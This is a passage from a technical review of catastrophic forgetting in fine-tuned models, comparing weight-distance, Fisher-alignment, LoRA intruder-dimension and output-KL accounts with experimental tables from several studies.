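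The test most relevant to weight-space distance added an L2 penalty on movement away from the starting weights. In the attention model with 100 tuning examples, the weights moved much less with the penalty, but spillover stayed large when A and B overlapped strongly. Sliwa and colleagues found that a plain L2 penalty reduced forgetting in a language model. The two results are compatible because a penalty can reduce unwanted change without removing it.

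The experiments used 50 steps of Adam, whereas the theorem assumes gradient descent run to convergence. None of the models was a language model, and Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming the mechanism in real language models would need a more detailed study.

### Direction and forgetting in language models

Correlations from larger models also support the view that direction matters more than size. *MixSD* (2026) introduces a way to teach a language model new facts with less forgetting. The original model generates the training text, producing each token either with or without the new fact in its prompt. On a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, ordinary SFT on a set of invented facts cut the average score on five general benchmarks from 82.6% to 43.2%. With the new method, the average stayed between 74.3% and 79.9%, and the model recalled 85% to 99% of the facts.

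To find out why, the researchers took about 40 checkpoints at each of three model sizes. For each one they computed the squared length of Δθ and an alignment ratio,

R = (ΔθᵀFΔθ/‖Δθ‖²) ÷ (the average diagonal entry of F)

using only the diagonal of F. Dividing by ‖Δθ‖² removes the length, so R depends only on direction, and a random direction has an expected R of 1. For the two-weight model with Fisher values of 10,000 and 1, R is about 2 when only the first weight moves and 0.0002 when only the second does.

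| Model | Correlation of squared length with forgetting | Correlation of R with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 0.10 | 0.57 |

At every size, direction tracked forgetting better than length did. But length could not predict much if it hardly varied, and *MixSD* reports that SFT and the new method often moved the weights about equally far. The low correlations show that length cannot explain the difference between these two methods, though it might predict forgetting better over a wider range of lengths. R also had an advantage, because the researchers estimated F from 979 examples drawn from the same five benchmarks they used to measure forgetting. This requires knowing in advance which skills are at risk.

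### Intruder dimensions

Other researchers look for harmful directions in the weight matrices themselves, which requires no test data. Each singular value of a matrix has an input direction and an output direction, called singular vectors. The matrix turns a vector along the input direction into one along the output direction and scales its length by the singular value. The leading singular vectors are those with the largest singular values.

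Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, took the top ten singular vectors of each fine-tuned weight matrix and computed the cosine between each of these and every singular vector of the original matrix. They called a vector an intruder dimension if all its cosines fell below a set threshold. RoBERTa-base and Llama 2-7B had many intruder dimensions after LoRA and almost none after full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

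The number of intruders rose with forgetting. The Spearman correlation was 0.971 for RoBERTa (across checkpoints from runs with several learning rates) and 0.59 for Llama 2-7B. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model. However, a higher learning rate produced more intruders and more forgetting, and it would normally also produce a larger update, so these correlations cannot separate the effect of direction from the effect of size.

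Shuttleworth and colleagues then weakened the top intruder dimension in each matrix of a fine-tuned model. In Llama 2-7B tuned on mathematics with rank 256, cutting it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the prediction error that fine-tuning had added on pre-training text, and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. With rank 16, the same cut removed 46.5% of the added error but lowered test accuracy by 15%. As a control, they weakened original singular vectors of similar strength, and forgetting increased.

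They conclude that intruders cause forgetting. The intervention supports this, but it does not hold the size of the weight change constant. An intruder comes mostly from the update, so weakening it moves the matrix back towards its original values, whereas weakening an original singular vector moves the matrix further away. Weight distance alone would therefore have predicted both results.

Forgetting also has causes other than intruders. In tests on a single task, full fine-tuning usually caused more forgetting than LoRA, even though it created almost no intruders. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, however, LoRA added intruders with each task and lost more of its earlier skills than full fine-tuning. A count of intruders may help to compare two LoRA models, but it cannot be used to rank a LoRA model against a fully fine-tuned one.

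*VeFA* (2025) questions whether cosines between singular vectors measure forgetting. An update can reorder the singular vectors without destroying anything, yet this lowers the cosine between the old and new first vectors. This is a good objection to comparing vectors rank by rank, but a weaker one to the test that Shuttleworth and colleagues used, which looks for the best match among all the original vectors. Mixing is a bigger problem for that test. As they show, a vector that combines n original vectors equally has a cosine of only 1/√n with each of them, so an equal mixture of five would count as an intruder at a threshold of 0.5. *VeFA* instead defines intruders relative to the whole subspace that the original vectors span.

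### The strength at which an intruder appears

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict how strong a LoRA update must be before it creates an intruder. They multiply a trained update by a factor s, so that s = 1 is the update as trained and s = 2 doubles it. The predicted critical value for a given weight matrix W is

s* = θ̄/(γσ₁(BA))

Here σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the product of the two LoRA matrices, and γ is LoRA's fixed scale factor, usually the setting α divided by the rank. Their product, γσ₁(BA), is the strength of the trained update in its strongest direction. The threshold θ̄ is the strength a new direction needs to stand out from those already in W. If θ̄ is 6, γ is 2 and σ₁(BA) is 1.5, the trained update has a strength of 3 and s* is 2, so doubling the update should produce an intruder.

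θ̄ depends only on the original matrix. For a square W with p singular values σᵢ, the formula is

1/θ̄ = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

where z is a point just above the largest singular value. Every term in the sum is at least 1/z, so θ̄ is never greater than z. Shuttleworth and colleagues had suggested that a random new direction stronger than the largest singular value should create an intruder, and by this formula a weaker one may be enough. The derivation assumes that the new direction bears no special relation to the singular vectors of W. It also leaves open how far above the largest singular value to place z. Over the range that Xie and Alanwar considered reasonable, the choice typically changed θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 on their main models.

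They tested the law on 18 LoRA adapters, with ranks of 16 and 256, for seven models with about 3 to 8 billion weights. Most of the adapters taught mathematics. For each of 9,840 matrix-adapter pairs, they increased s in small steps and recorded the value of s at which the first intruder appeared. The table compares the law with some alternatives, and its last column shows how well each predictor ranked the matrices within an adapter.

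| Predictor of the threshold | Within a factor of two | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The law, in the version fixed beforehand | 82% | 0.66 |
| The adapter's own measured median, for every matrix | 83% | none |
| The largest singular value of W in place of θ̄ | 71% | 0.72 |
| The law, combining two ways of placing z | 98% | 0.83 |

The 82% is weaker evidence than it seems, because thresholds within an adapter lie close together and predicting the same value for all of them works just as well. Xie and Alanwar point out that finding that value requires running the scans, while the law requires only the weights. The simpler rule based on the largest singular value ranks the matrices slightly better than the law's main version, and the combined version is clearly the best. Xie and Alanwar chose the combined version after seeing their results, but it then predicted 99.7% of thresholds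 to within a factor of two on six adapters that other people had trained.

### What happens to the model beyond the threshold

A new singular vector matters to users only if the model's behaviour changes with it, so Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity on encyclopedia text as they scaled 16 of the adapters. For each adapter, they recorded the first strength at which perplexity exceeded 1.5 times that of the original model. This strength was typically 1.4 times the adapter's median intruder threshold, and the two had a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Xie and Alanwar used measured thresholds, so these results do not test the formula for s*.

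Scaling up an update can raise perplexity abruptly. A rank-256 mathematics adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, with a median threshold of 1.74, had perplexities of 6.3, 7.2, 13.7 and 15,562 at s = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Over the same range, perplexity rose only from 6.6 to 7.8 for a rank-16 instruction adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, which had a median threshold of 3.80. A rank-256 mathematics adapter for Mistral-7B had a median threshold of 0.65, so most of its matrices had intruders even without scaling. Its perplexity rose from 9.7 at s = 1 to 9,092 at s = 2.

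The Llama figures also show where the quadratic formula from the previous section stops working. If prediction error grew with the square of s, each doubling of s would add four times as much error as the one before. The three doublings added 0.13, 0.64 and 7.0 nats. The second increase is 4.8 times the first, which is close to quadratic growth, but the third is 11 times the second.

Scaling an adapter leaves its direction unchanged, so this experiment varies only size. It shows that size matters a great deal within one direction. Direction helps determine how large a change a model can tolerate.

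### Updates of equal norm

To separate the two influences, Xie and Alanwar divided a model's weight matrices into those above their threshold at a given s, according to the law, and those below it. They applied the adapter only to the first group in one condition and only to the second in the other, keeping the total Frobenius norm of the change the same in both.

On Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when the change was applied to the matrices above the threshold, and to 39 when it was applied to those below. The paper reports this as up to 240 times more forgetting, which is the ratio of the two perplexities. Prediction error rose by 7.6 and 2.1 nats respectively, a ratio of 3.6. On Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose by 4.20 in one condition and 2.69 in the other, a ratio of about 1.6. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was about 1.5.

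The Mistral comparison was also lopsided. At the strength tested, 221 matrices were above the threshold, apparently leaving only three below it, since the model has 224 such matrices. Each of the three would have had to change far more for the two groups to have the same total norm. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that matching the norms pushed some of the matrices in the lower group past their own thresholds, and they call the ratios conservative for that reason. But a change throughout the network may also do more harm than a change in three places for reasons unrelated to intruders. The Qwen test split the matrices 143 to 53, so its ratio of 1.6 is a better guide to the effect of the threshold.

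Even this comparison varies which matrices change but keeps the adapter's direction within each one. Xie and Alanwar varied direction itself by applying artificial updates to about 24 matrices of the Qwen model. At s = 1, all updates to a given matrix had the same Frobenius norm, 2θ̄.

| Direction of the update | When intruders appeared |
|---|---|
| One random direction | In every matrix, typically at s = 0.5, as predicted |
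| 16 random directions | At about three times that strength (predicted: four times) |
| One direction along the leading singular vectors of W | Never |
| Several directions along the leading singular vectors | Never |
| One direction along weaker singular vectors of W | Never, though a new large singular value appeared near s = 0.5 |

The prediction for 16 directions follows from the definition of the Frobenius norm. Dividing a norm of 2θ̄ equally among 16 perpendicular directions gives each a strength of 2θ̄/√16 = θ̄/2, so s has to reach 2. In two fully fine-tuned models, Xie and Alanwar found that the update was spread over roughly 350 to 390 directions, with the strongest typically below 1% of θ̄. This explains why full fine-tuning creates almost no intruders, but not why it still causes forgetting.

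The artificial updates are the cleanest test of direction at equal size, but the outcome measured was whether an intruder appeared, not whether the model's answers changed. The clipped fine-tune of Liu and colleagues, which did far more damage than random changes of similar length, is closer to a test of behaviour. But it came from a failed training run, so it may exaggerate how much direction matters in successful ones.

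### Strength in one direction is also a size

Xie and Alanwar turned their law into a rule for training. Before fine-tuning, they set LoRA's scale factor separately for each matrix so that the final update would reach no more than 70% of θ̄. On Mistral-7B with rank 256, an ordinary adapter raised perplexity on encyclopedia text by 4.71. With the limit, the increase was 1.77, or 62% smaller, and the model did slightly better on the new task. On Qwen2.5-7B, where few matrices were near their thresholds, the rule changed almost nothing.

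Two control experiments suggest that most of the gain came from making the update smaller. In one, the researchers used the same scale factor for every matrix, matched to the average strength under their rule, and the results were about as good. In the other, they kept the usual scale factor and halved the learning rate. The increase in perplexity fell by 76%, to 1.12, and mathematics accuracy was 68.8%, against 64.6% for the ordinary adapter. The share of matrices with intruders also fell, from 91% to 27%.

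These results count against the size view less than the paper's emphasis on direction suggests. σ₁(BA) is the spectral norm of the unscaled update, so the law compares one measure of size with a limit that depends on the matrix. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, explicitly treat the same quantity as a size. As RoBERTa-base learned to judge sentence similarity through LoRA, the adapter's spectral norm grew and accuracy on pre-training text fell. Both changed during training, so the trend alone does not prove that one caused the other. Wi and Park then capped the adapter's singular values at a limit based on the distribution of singular values in the original matrix, and they report less forgetting.

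They also argue on theoretical grounds that an update causes a minimum loss of old knowledge, which grows with the norm of the update multiplied by the smallest eigenvalue of F. But networks have directions that leave every output unchanged, such as the rescalings in the previous section. F has an eigenvalue of zero along these directions, so the guaranteed minimum is also zero. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the smallest eigenvalue only over directions that the tuning examples produce.

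Measuring tangent-space overlap or the alignment ratio R requires a sample of the inputs whose answers should stay the same, while the intruder threshold requires only the weights. However, the threshold is specific to LoRA, and Xie and Alanwar compared it mainly with perplexity on general text, an average that can hide changes in individual answers.

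## The view that outputs must be compared directly

A team can also ignore the weights, run the old and new models on the same prompts and measure how far apart their output distributions are. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting follows the forward KL divergence between the old model and the new one, and that prompts from the new task are enough to measure that divergence. The team already has those prompts from training, so if they are right, it can estimate the damage to old skills without having to list them.

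The quantity is

E[KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))], averaged over prompts x from the new task

where π₀ is the old model and π the new one. Δθ does not appear in it, so a long update and a short one should cause equal forgetting if they change the outputs on the new task equally.

### Tests on language models

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion weights, separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use (writing correct calls to outside software). They used SFT and an RL method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). SFT needs worked solutions, which the mathematics data lacked, so DeepSeek R1 wrote them. GPT-4o wrote the science solutions. The researchers kept only the solutions that reached the known answer.

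The comparison used a range of settings for both SFT and RL, because a result from one run of each could depend on the settings chosen. The SFT sweep covered five learning rates, two schedules, four batch sizes and one or two passes over the data, or 80 possible combinations. The RL sweep covered ten. The RL loss had no penalty for moving away from the old model.

At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept more of their scores on the six benchmarks of older skills. Across both methods, a quadratic curve relating forgetting to KL had an R² of 0.71. This is a fairly strong fit, but the errors around the curve are still about 54% (√(1 − 0.71)) as large as the original spread in forgetting. KL is therefore more reliable for separating mild updates from damaging ones than for predicting how many points a model will lose.

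Larger models showed the same trade-off. When the researchers repeated the SFT runs on science questions using models with 7 and 14 billion weights, the models started with higher general scores but still lost a substantial part of them as they were trained to high accuracy. RL also caused less forgetting than SFT in a simulated robot, where a 7-billion-weight model learned to lift a can and the researchers measured how well it could still open and close drawers.

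### A toy network for comparing predictors

Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller test to compare KL with the alternatives over many more runs. In ParityMNIST, a network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different output distributions are perfectly accurate. The network has three layers and about 536,000 weights. The researchers first trained it on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

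They fine-tuned with GRPO, with GRPO plus a KL penalty, and with SFT on three sets of labels that teach the task equally well. The first set labels every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The second labels each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5. The third, the "oracle", draws its labels from whichever fully correct distribution is closest in KL to the network's original output. If the original network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2, learning the first set perfectly moves it ln 5, or 1.61 nats, away in reverse KL. The second set moves it 0.92 nats and the oracle set 0.

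With 15 learning rates and checkpoints saved during training, the sweep produced about 500 models for each of the five methods. The researchers fitted a quadratic curve for each candidate predictor.

| Predictor of forgetting in the toy network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, new task | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions, new task | 0.56 |
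| Fisher-weighted L2 weight change | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of weight change | 0.58 |
| L1 weight change | 0.34 |
| L2 activation change | 0.55 |
| L1 activation change | 0.52 |

Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. Changes in activations (the numbers passed between layers) followed a different curve for each training method, so a team would need to know the method to interpret them.

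The table is good evidence that KL predicts forgetting better than weight distance in this network, but it does not establish the same for large language models. Qwen2.5-3B has about 5,600 times as many weights, and a language model writes hundreds of tokens, whereas this network makes a single choice among ten labels. The network's two tasks also share ten output units. Training that pushes every even digit towards label 0 may also directly push clothing towards class 0, which could tie forgetting to new-task KL more tightly than in a language model. KL's score fell from 0.96 in this network to 0.71 in the language models. The published comparison of KL with rival measures covers only the small network, and it omits the plain L2 norm of Δθ, which is what weight-space distance usually means.

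Comparing outputs does not guarantee a good prediction either. The L2 distance between output distributions predicted no better than the spectral norm of the weight change, although it used the same outputs as KL. A fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 is a hundredfold change in the ratio KL uses, but it barely affects L2 distance. This may explain why KL predicted better, though nobody has tested this.

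### From the new task to the old one

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a change on digits should indicate damage on clothing. They examined single training steps in the toy network and computed the direction in weight space that would raise the error on clothing fastest. Steps that caused a larger KL change on digits pointed more towards that direction. The link between the two tasks therefore appears during training as well as at the end, but it is still a correlation.

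Theory gives firmer support to KL on the old task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that the change in average reward on an old task cannot exceed

B √(HD/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average forward KL per token on text that the old model writes for old-task prompts. For answers of up to 200 tokens marked right or wrong, a D of 0.0001 nats limits the loss to 10 percentage points. A D of 0.01 gives a limit of 100 points, which is no limit at all.

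The bound requires prompts from the old tasks, which a team without a full list of those tasks does not have. Luo and colleagues argue that new-task KL can replace old-task KL only when the two tasks are close enough. In their vision-language models, penalising KL on the new task slowed learning and did not reduce forgetting.

### The low score of Fisher-weighted distance

Fisher-weighted distance accounted for 58% of the variation in forgetting, while KL divergence accounted for 96%. This gap is puzzling because, for small updates, KL is approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, so the two measures should give nearly the same result.

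Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the Fisher matrix over images from the old task, clothing, but measured KL on images from the new task, digits. This difference can explain why the two measures disagree, but not why the Fisher measure predicted forgetting less well. An accurate Fisher-weighted distance on clothing would approximate the KL on clothing, which the bound from Luo and colleagues connects directly to forgetting, so it ought to predict forgetting at least as well as the KL on digits.

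The cause may be that many of the updates were too large for the formula, but this is a conjecture. The highest learning rate in the sweep was more than 300 times the lowest. The fitted curve would absorb an error that multiplied every estimate by the same factor, but large steps can cause errors that differ from one input to the next, for example when an update lowers the score of the first of two answers by 6 relative to the second.

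| Old probabilities | Second-order estimate of KL | True KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.18 | 1.55 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 4.32 | 2.69 |

The formula's estimate is too low by a factor of nearly nine for the confident prediction and too high by a factor of 1.6 for the uncertain one. A network that has closely fitted 500 clothing pictures may be very confident about many of them. Its Fisher values would then be small, so the formula would give a small value even for an update big enough to overturn those predictions.

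Another conjecture is that the Fisher matrix was a rough approximation. The full matrix for this network has about 290 billion entries, and the name "Fisher-weighted L2" suggests that only the diagonal was used, with one value per weight, as in EWC. Luo and colleagues make both approximations when deriving their own training method, first dropping the higher-order terms and then keeping only the diagonal. Their results do not show how much each approximation reduces accuracy, and they did not study ParityMNIST.

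These explanations could be tested by computing the true KL on clothing for the same models. If it predicted forgetting as well as new-task KL does, the problem would be the Fisher approximation. Evaluating ΔθᵀFΔθ with the full matrix would then show whether the error came from using only the diagonal or from the step size. This does not require storing the matrix, since the product depends only on how the scores change along Δθ. Until these tests are done, the 0.58 is stronger evidence against this particular estimate than against Fisher-weighted distance in general. In the *MixSD* experiments on real language models, a diagonal Fisher measure of direction tracked forgetting better than the length of the update did.

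### Why on-policy training moves less in KL

If KL governs forgetting, RL's advantage must come from reaching the same accuracy with a smaller KL. Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with a lemma about rejection sampling, in which answers are drawn from a model and the wrong ones are thrown away. Among all distributions that give only correct answers, the distribution of the remaining answers has the smallest reverse KL from the model.

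Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and both A and B are correct. Discarding C and rescaling gives A 0.75 and B 0.25, so A remains three times as likely as B. The table compares this with other ways of never answering C.

| New probabilities of A, B and C | KL of new from old (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.37 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.51 |
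| 0, 1, 0 | 1.61 |

The proof is short. Write S for the set of correct answers, p for the old distribution and q for any distribution that uses only correct answers. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p(·|S)) − ln p(S)

The last term equals −ln 0.8, or 0.22, for every q. The other term is zero only if q is the rescaled distribution. SFT does not specifically pull the model towards that distribution. If the person or model that wrote the training answers always chose B, SFT pulls the model towards the last row.

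The lemma concerns reverse KL, while the law uses forward KL, which becomes infinite when the probability of C drops to exactly zero. Trained models rarely assign C a probability of exactly zero, and for any given total probability of being correct, both versions of KL are smallest when A and B keep their ratio. If C has a probability of 0.01, the forward KL is 0.43 nats when A and B stay at 3 to 1, and 2.74 nats when B has 0.98 and A has 0.01.

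Shenfeld and colleagues extend the lemma to a whole training run. When rewards are 0 or 1, a policy-gradient step moves the model towards its own distribution over correct answers, rescaled to sum to 1. They describe RL as repeatedly finding the closest fully correct distribution and then the model that best fits it. They state as a theorem that this process converges to the fully correct model with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point.

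The theorem requires the set of available models to be convex in the sense that averaging the log-probabilities of any two models in the set, then rescaling, gives another model in the set. Exponential families have this property, but the researchers acknowledge that neural networks in general do not, so a real network may end up somewhere other than where the theorem predicts. The detailed version also assumes that every model in the set gives every answer some probability. If any answer is wrong, no such model can be fully correct, so the theorem can at best describe a limit that training approaches.

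Ordinary gradient steps also depart from the theorem. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the expected policy-gradient step changes that score in proportion to π(y)(R(y) − J), where R(y) is the reward and J is the average reward. In the example J is 0.8, so A's score rises by 0.12 units, B's rises by 0.04 and C's falls by 0.16. This makes A more than three times as likely as B. Training for long enough towards the original target would bring the ratio back to three to one, but RL computes a new target from the altered model after each step.

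*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports this kind of drift in a small simulation of GRPO with three correct tokens. The probability of a correct answer stayed high, while the ratios between the three tokens' probabilities grew steadily. This happened even when the tokens started out almost equally likely, because random sampling picked some more often than others. RL may therefore stay closer to the old model than SFT does without reaching the KL-minimal solution.

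### Comparing four training objectives

GRPO takes its training answers from a different source than SFT does, and it also lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences by training on the science questions in four ways.

| | Also learns from wrong answers | Learns only from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the model itself | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
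| Answers from outside | SimPO | SFT |

1–0 Reinforce trains the model on its own correct answers, while SimPO trains it to prefer a supplied correct answer over a supplied wrong one. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, reached the same accuracy as the other two with much less KL divergence. The difference therefore depended on where the answers came from, not on whether training used wrong ones.

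The oracle labels in the toy network provide a more direct test of the explanation. They come from outside the training loop, yet SFT on them caused less forgetting than RL did. If low KL is what protects old skills, this is expected, because the oracle labels specify the KL-minimal solution and RL only approaches it. In another toy experiment, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network on both tasks, to within noise. On-policy training therefore seems to be one way of finding a target that preserves old skills, and SFT can do as well if given such a target.

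### On-policy text with an outside target

The lemma depends on the model writing its own training text and on the reward only reweighting that text. Distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match a "teacher" model's token probabilities, can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Even when the student writes the text, it is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at every token.

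To isolate the effect of the training text's source, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled Llama-3.1-8B teachers into Llama-3.2-1B students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, with either the student or the teacher writing the text. At the lower of two learning rates, the average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and the source of the text made little difference. In a finer sweep on the arithmetic task, students forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison when the teacher wrote the text.

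This is a serious problem for the idea that on-policy text by itself protects old skills, but not for the KL law. A lower learning rate would normally also produce a smaller KL, and the source of the text has no special role in the law.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found larger losses with self-distillation. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, using as the teacher a version of the same model that also saw feedback in its prompt. With a fixed teacher, accuracy in mathematics fell from 56.4% after the first stage to 34.4% at the end, and accuracy in tool use fell from 48.9% before any training to 9.9% at the end. The models trained with GRPO finished above the original model in every category. The self-distilled models also changed more than the GRPO models in both weights and responses, which fits the view that the training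 target matters more than who writes the text.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that combining on-policy RL, LoRA and a large pretrained model prevented forgetting in robot-control models, and that removing any one of the three brought forgetting back.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, give a mathematical account of why the target matters. In the simplest case they treat, a model splits its probability between an old behaviour, with share β, and a new one, and the two never produce the same output. If training uses only examples of the new behaviour, the SFT loss is

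−ln(1 − β) + the error within the new behaviour

The first term is 0.69 when β is 0.5 and 0.11 when β is 0.1. Training therefore drives β to zero, even if the model reproduces the old behaviour perfectly. Their RL objective avoids this collapse, but its target explicitly includes a share of the old behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues' RL runs on language models had no such component, so this theory explains the losses under SFT better than it explains RL's success without a KL penalty.

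### What it costs to compare outputs

A team can measure KL on the new task only after training, because it must run the new model. Weight distance also requires the finished weights, so the extra work for KL is running the model, which is modest. *Retaining by Doing* describes an estimate of KL from only 100 examples, though the correlation with forgetting there was a moderate 0.52. The team also needs token probabilities from both versions, which a customer using a model through a company's website may be unable to get.

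A team that can run the new model can also benchmark it on old skills, which measures any loss of skill directly. KL is therefore most useful for skills that have no benchmark. But Shenfeld and colleagues could only check their law on skills they could test, so applying it to other skills assumes that those behave the same way.

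## Does the size of an update track forgetting across models and training methods?

Most of the evidence on weight distance in full-sized language models comes from experiments designed to answer other questions, such as which optimiser to use or whether LoRA protects old skills. Their results conflict, partly because the updates they compare differ in more than size.

### Muon and Adam on the same model

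Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples with Adam, Muon and a variant called Muon-PE. Muon makes the singular values of each training step nearly equal, and Muon-PE does this more precisely. To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy over five commonsense benchmarks, on which the original model scored 63.5%. They left out two other benchmarks because scores had improved. The accuracies below are means over three runs. The distances are relative to Adam's within each training method, so they do not show whether LoRA moved the weights less than full fine-tuning did.

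| Training | L2 distance (Adam = 1) | Mathematics (%) | Commonsense (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, Adam | 1.00 | 61.7 | 56.8 | 6.7 |
| Full, Muon | 2.37 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 8.1 |
| Full, Muon-PE | 2.71 | 57.9 | 54.1 | 9.4 |
| LoRA, Adam | 1.00 | 59.6 | 57.7 | 5.8 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.83 | 59.6 | 56.9 | 6.6 |
| LoRA, Muon-PE | 0.91 | 59.2 | 56.4 | 7.1 |

In Qu and colleagues' experiments with full fine-tuning, the optimisers that moved the weights further also caused more forgetting. After training on mathematics, Muon had moved the weights 5.6 times as far as Adam by cosine distance, and Muon-PE 7.4 times as far. The ratios were similar after training on code (5.9 and 6.9), but they measured forgetting only after training on mathematics.

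Forgetting grew much less than distance. Muon's L2 distance was 2.37 times Adam's, but it lost only 1.2 times as many benchmark points. If the two updates had pointed in the same direction, the quadratic formula would give 5.6 times as much KL for Muon. The directions surely differed, and benchmark scores need not fall in proportion to KL, but a team could not have predicted the extra forgetting from the extra distance.

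Under LoRA, both versions of Muon moved the weights less than Adam in L2 distance but forgot more, the opposite of what the size of the update would predict. The gaps in forgetting are only 0.8 and 1.3 points, and Qu and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, so the gaps may partly be noise.

Measuring the updates with a different norm would probably not make the prediction hold. The singular values of the two LoRA matrices were more even with Muon than with Adam, which suggests that Muon's updates were smaller in their strongest direction as well as overall.

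### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA "learns less and forgets less" than full fine-tuning. LoRA also forgot less in most later experiments. How much less it learns matters here, because a model that has barely changed will keep its old skills.

In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT-base, a small model for classifying text, on four tasks in turn and measured how far accuracy on each task fell after training on later ones. Over five seeds, accuracy fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. On RoBERTa-base, it fell by 24.2 and 1.7 points. However, the LoRA models finished with lower average accuracy (59.5% against 64.5% on BERT).

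The average accuracy just after each task was learned, calculated by adding the lost points back, was about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. LoRA therefore had much less accuracy to lose. The learning rate is a likely cause of this gap. Pandey used 0.00002 for both methods, while Qu and colleagues found that LoRA with Adam needed a rate 50 times that of full fine-tuning to get its best results on mathematics.

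Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They taught two models facts about 200 invented authors, tuned each method's settings, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on the new facts. They measured old skills by the average score on four benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge and instruction following.

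| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts (%) | Qwen3-4B: old skills (points) | Llama-3-8B: new facts (%) | Llama-3-8B: old skills (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Full, small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Full, L2 penalty on weight change | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Averaging with the original weights | 82.5 | −15.7 | 80.8 | −20.2 |
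| Loss-adaptive learning rate | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Even when LoRA learns almost as much as full fine-tuning, it forgets less, but only by 2.2 points on Qwen and 3.7 on Llama. The L2 penalty, which limits the size of the update but not its rank, protects old skills better than LoRA on Qwen and slightly worse on Llama, so a low rank is not necessary to reduce forgetting.

Experiments that vary LoRA's rank do not separate the effect of rank from the effect of update size. Qu and colleagues found that with Adam at a fixed learning rate, forgetting rose steadily as they increased the rank. With Muon, forgetting fell at first and rose quickly only beyond a rank of about 32 to 64. Either larger updates or updates in more directions could explain the rise, since a higher rank allows both.

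Pandey argues that LoRA helps because it freezes most of the model. In his tests, forgetting dropped sharply only when more than about 95% of the weights were frozen, and training only the final classifier caused about as little forgetting as LoRA. But freezing weights also limits how far the model can move from its starting point and how much it can learn, so the experiment is compatible with the view that forgetting depends on the size of the update.

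Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, found another sign that LoRA changes models less. They tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. LoRA avoided 86% of the losses caused by full fine-tuning, but also missed about 95% of its accidental gains. If LoRA specifically protected old skills, we would expect it to keep more of these gains.

The loss-adaptive learning rate gives the best results in the table. It comes from a bound, similar to the one behind the size view, that Prashant and colleagues apply to one training step at a time. A step of length s can change the log-probability of an old answer by at most C₁s + C₂s², where C₁ and C₂ are unknown constants. In plain gradient descent, s is the learning rate times the length of the gradient, and they prove that this gradient is no longer than a constant times the square root of the current training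 loss. They therefore set the learning rate in proportion to 1/√loss, so it doubles when the loss falls from 4 to 1.

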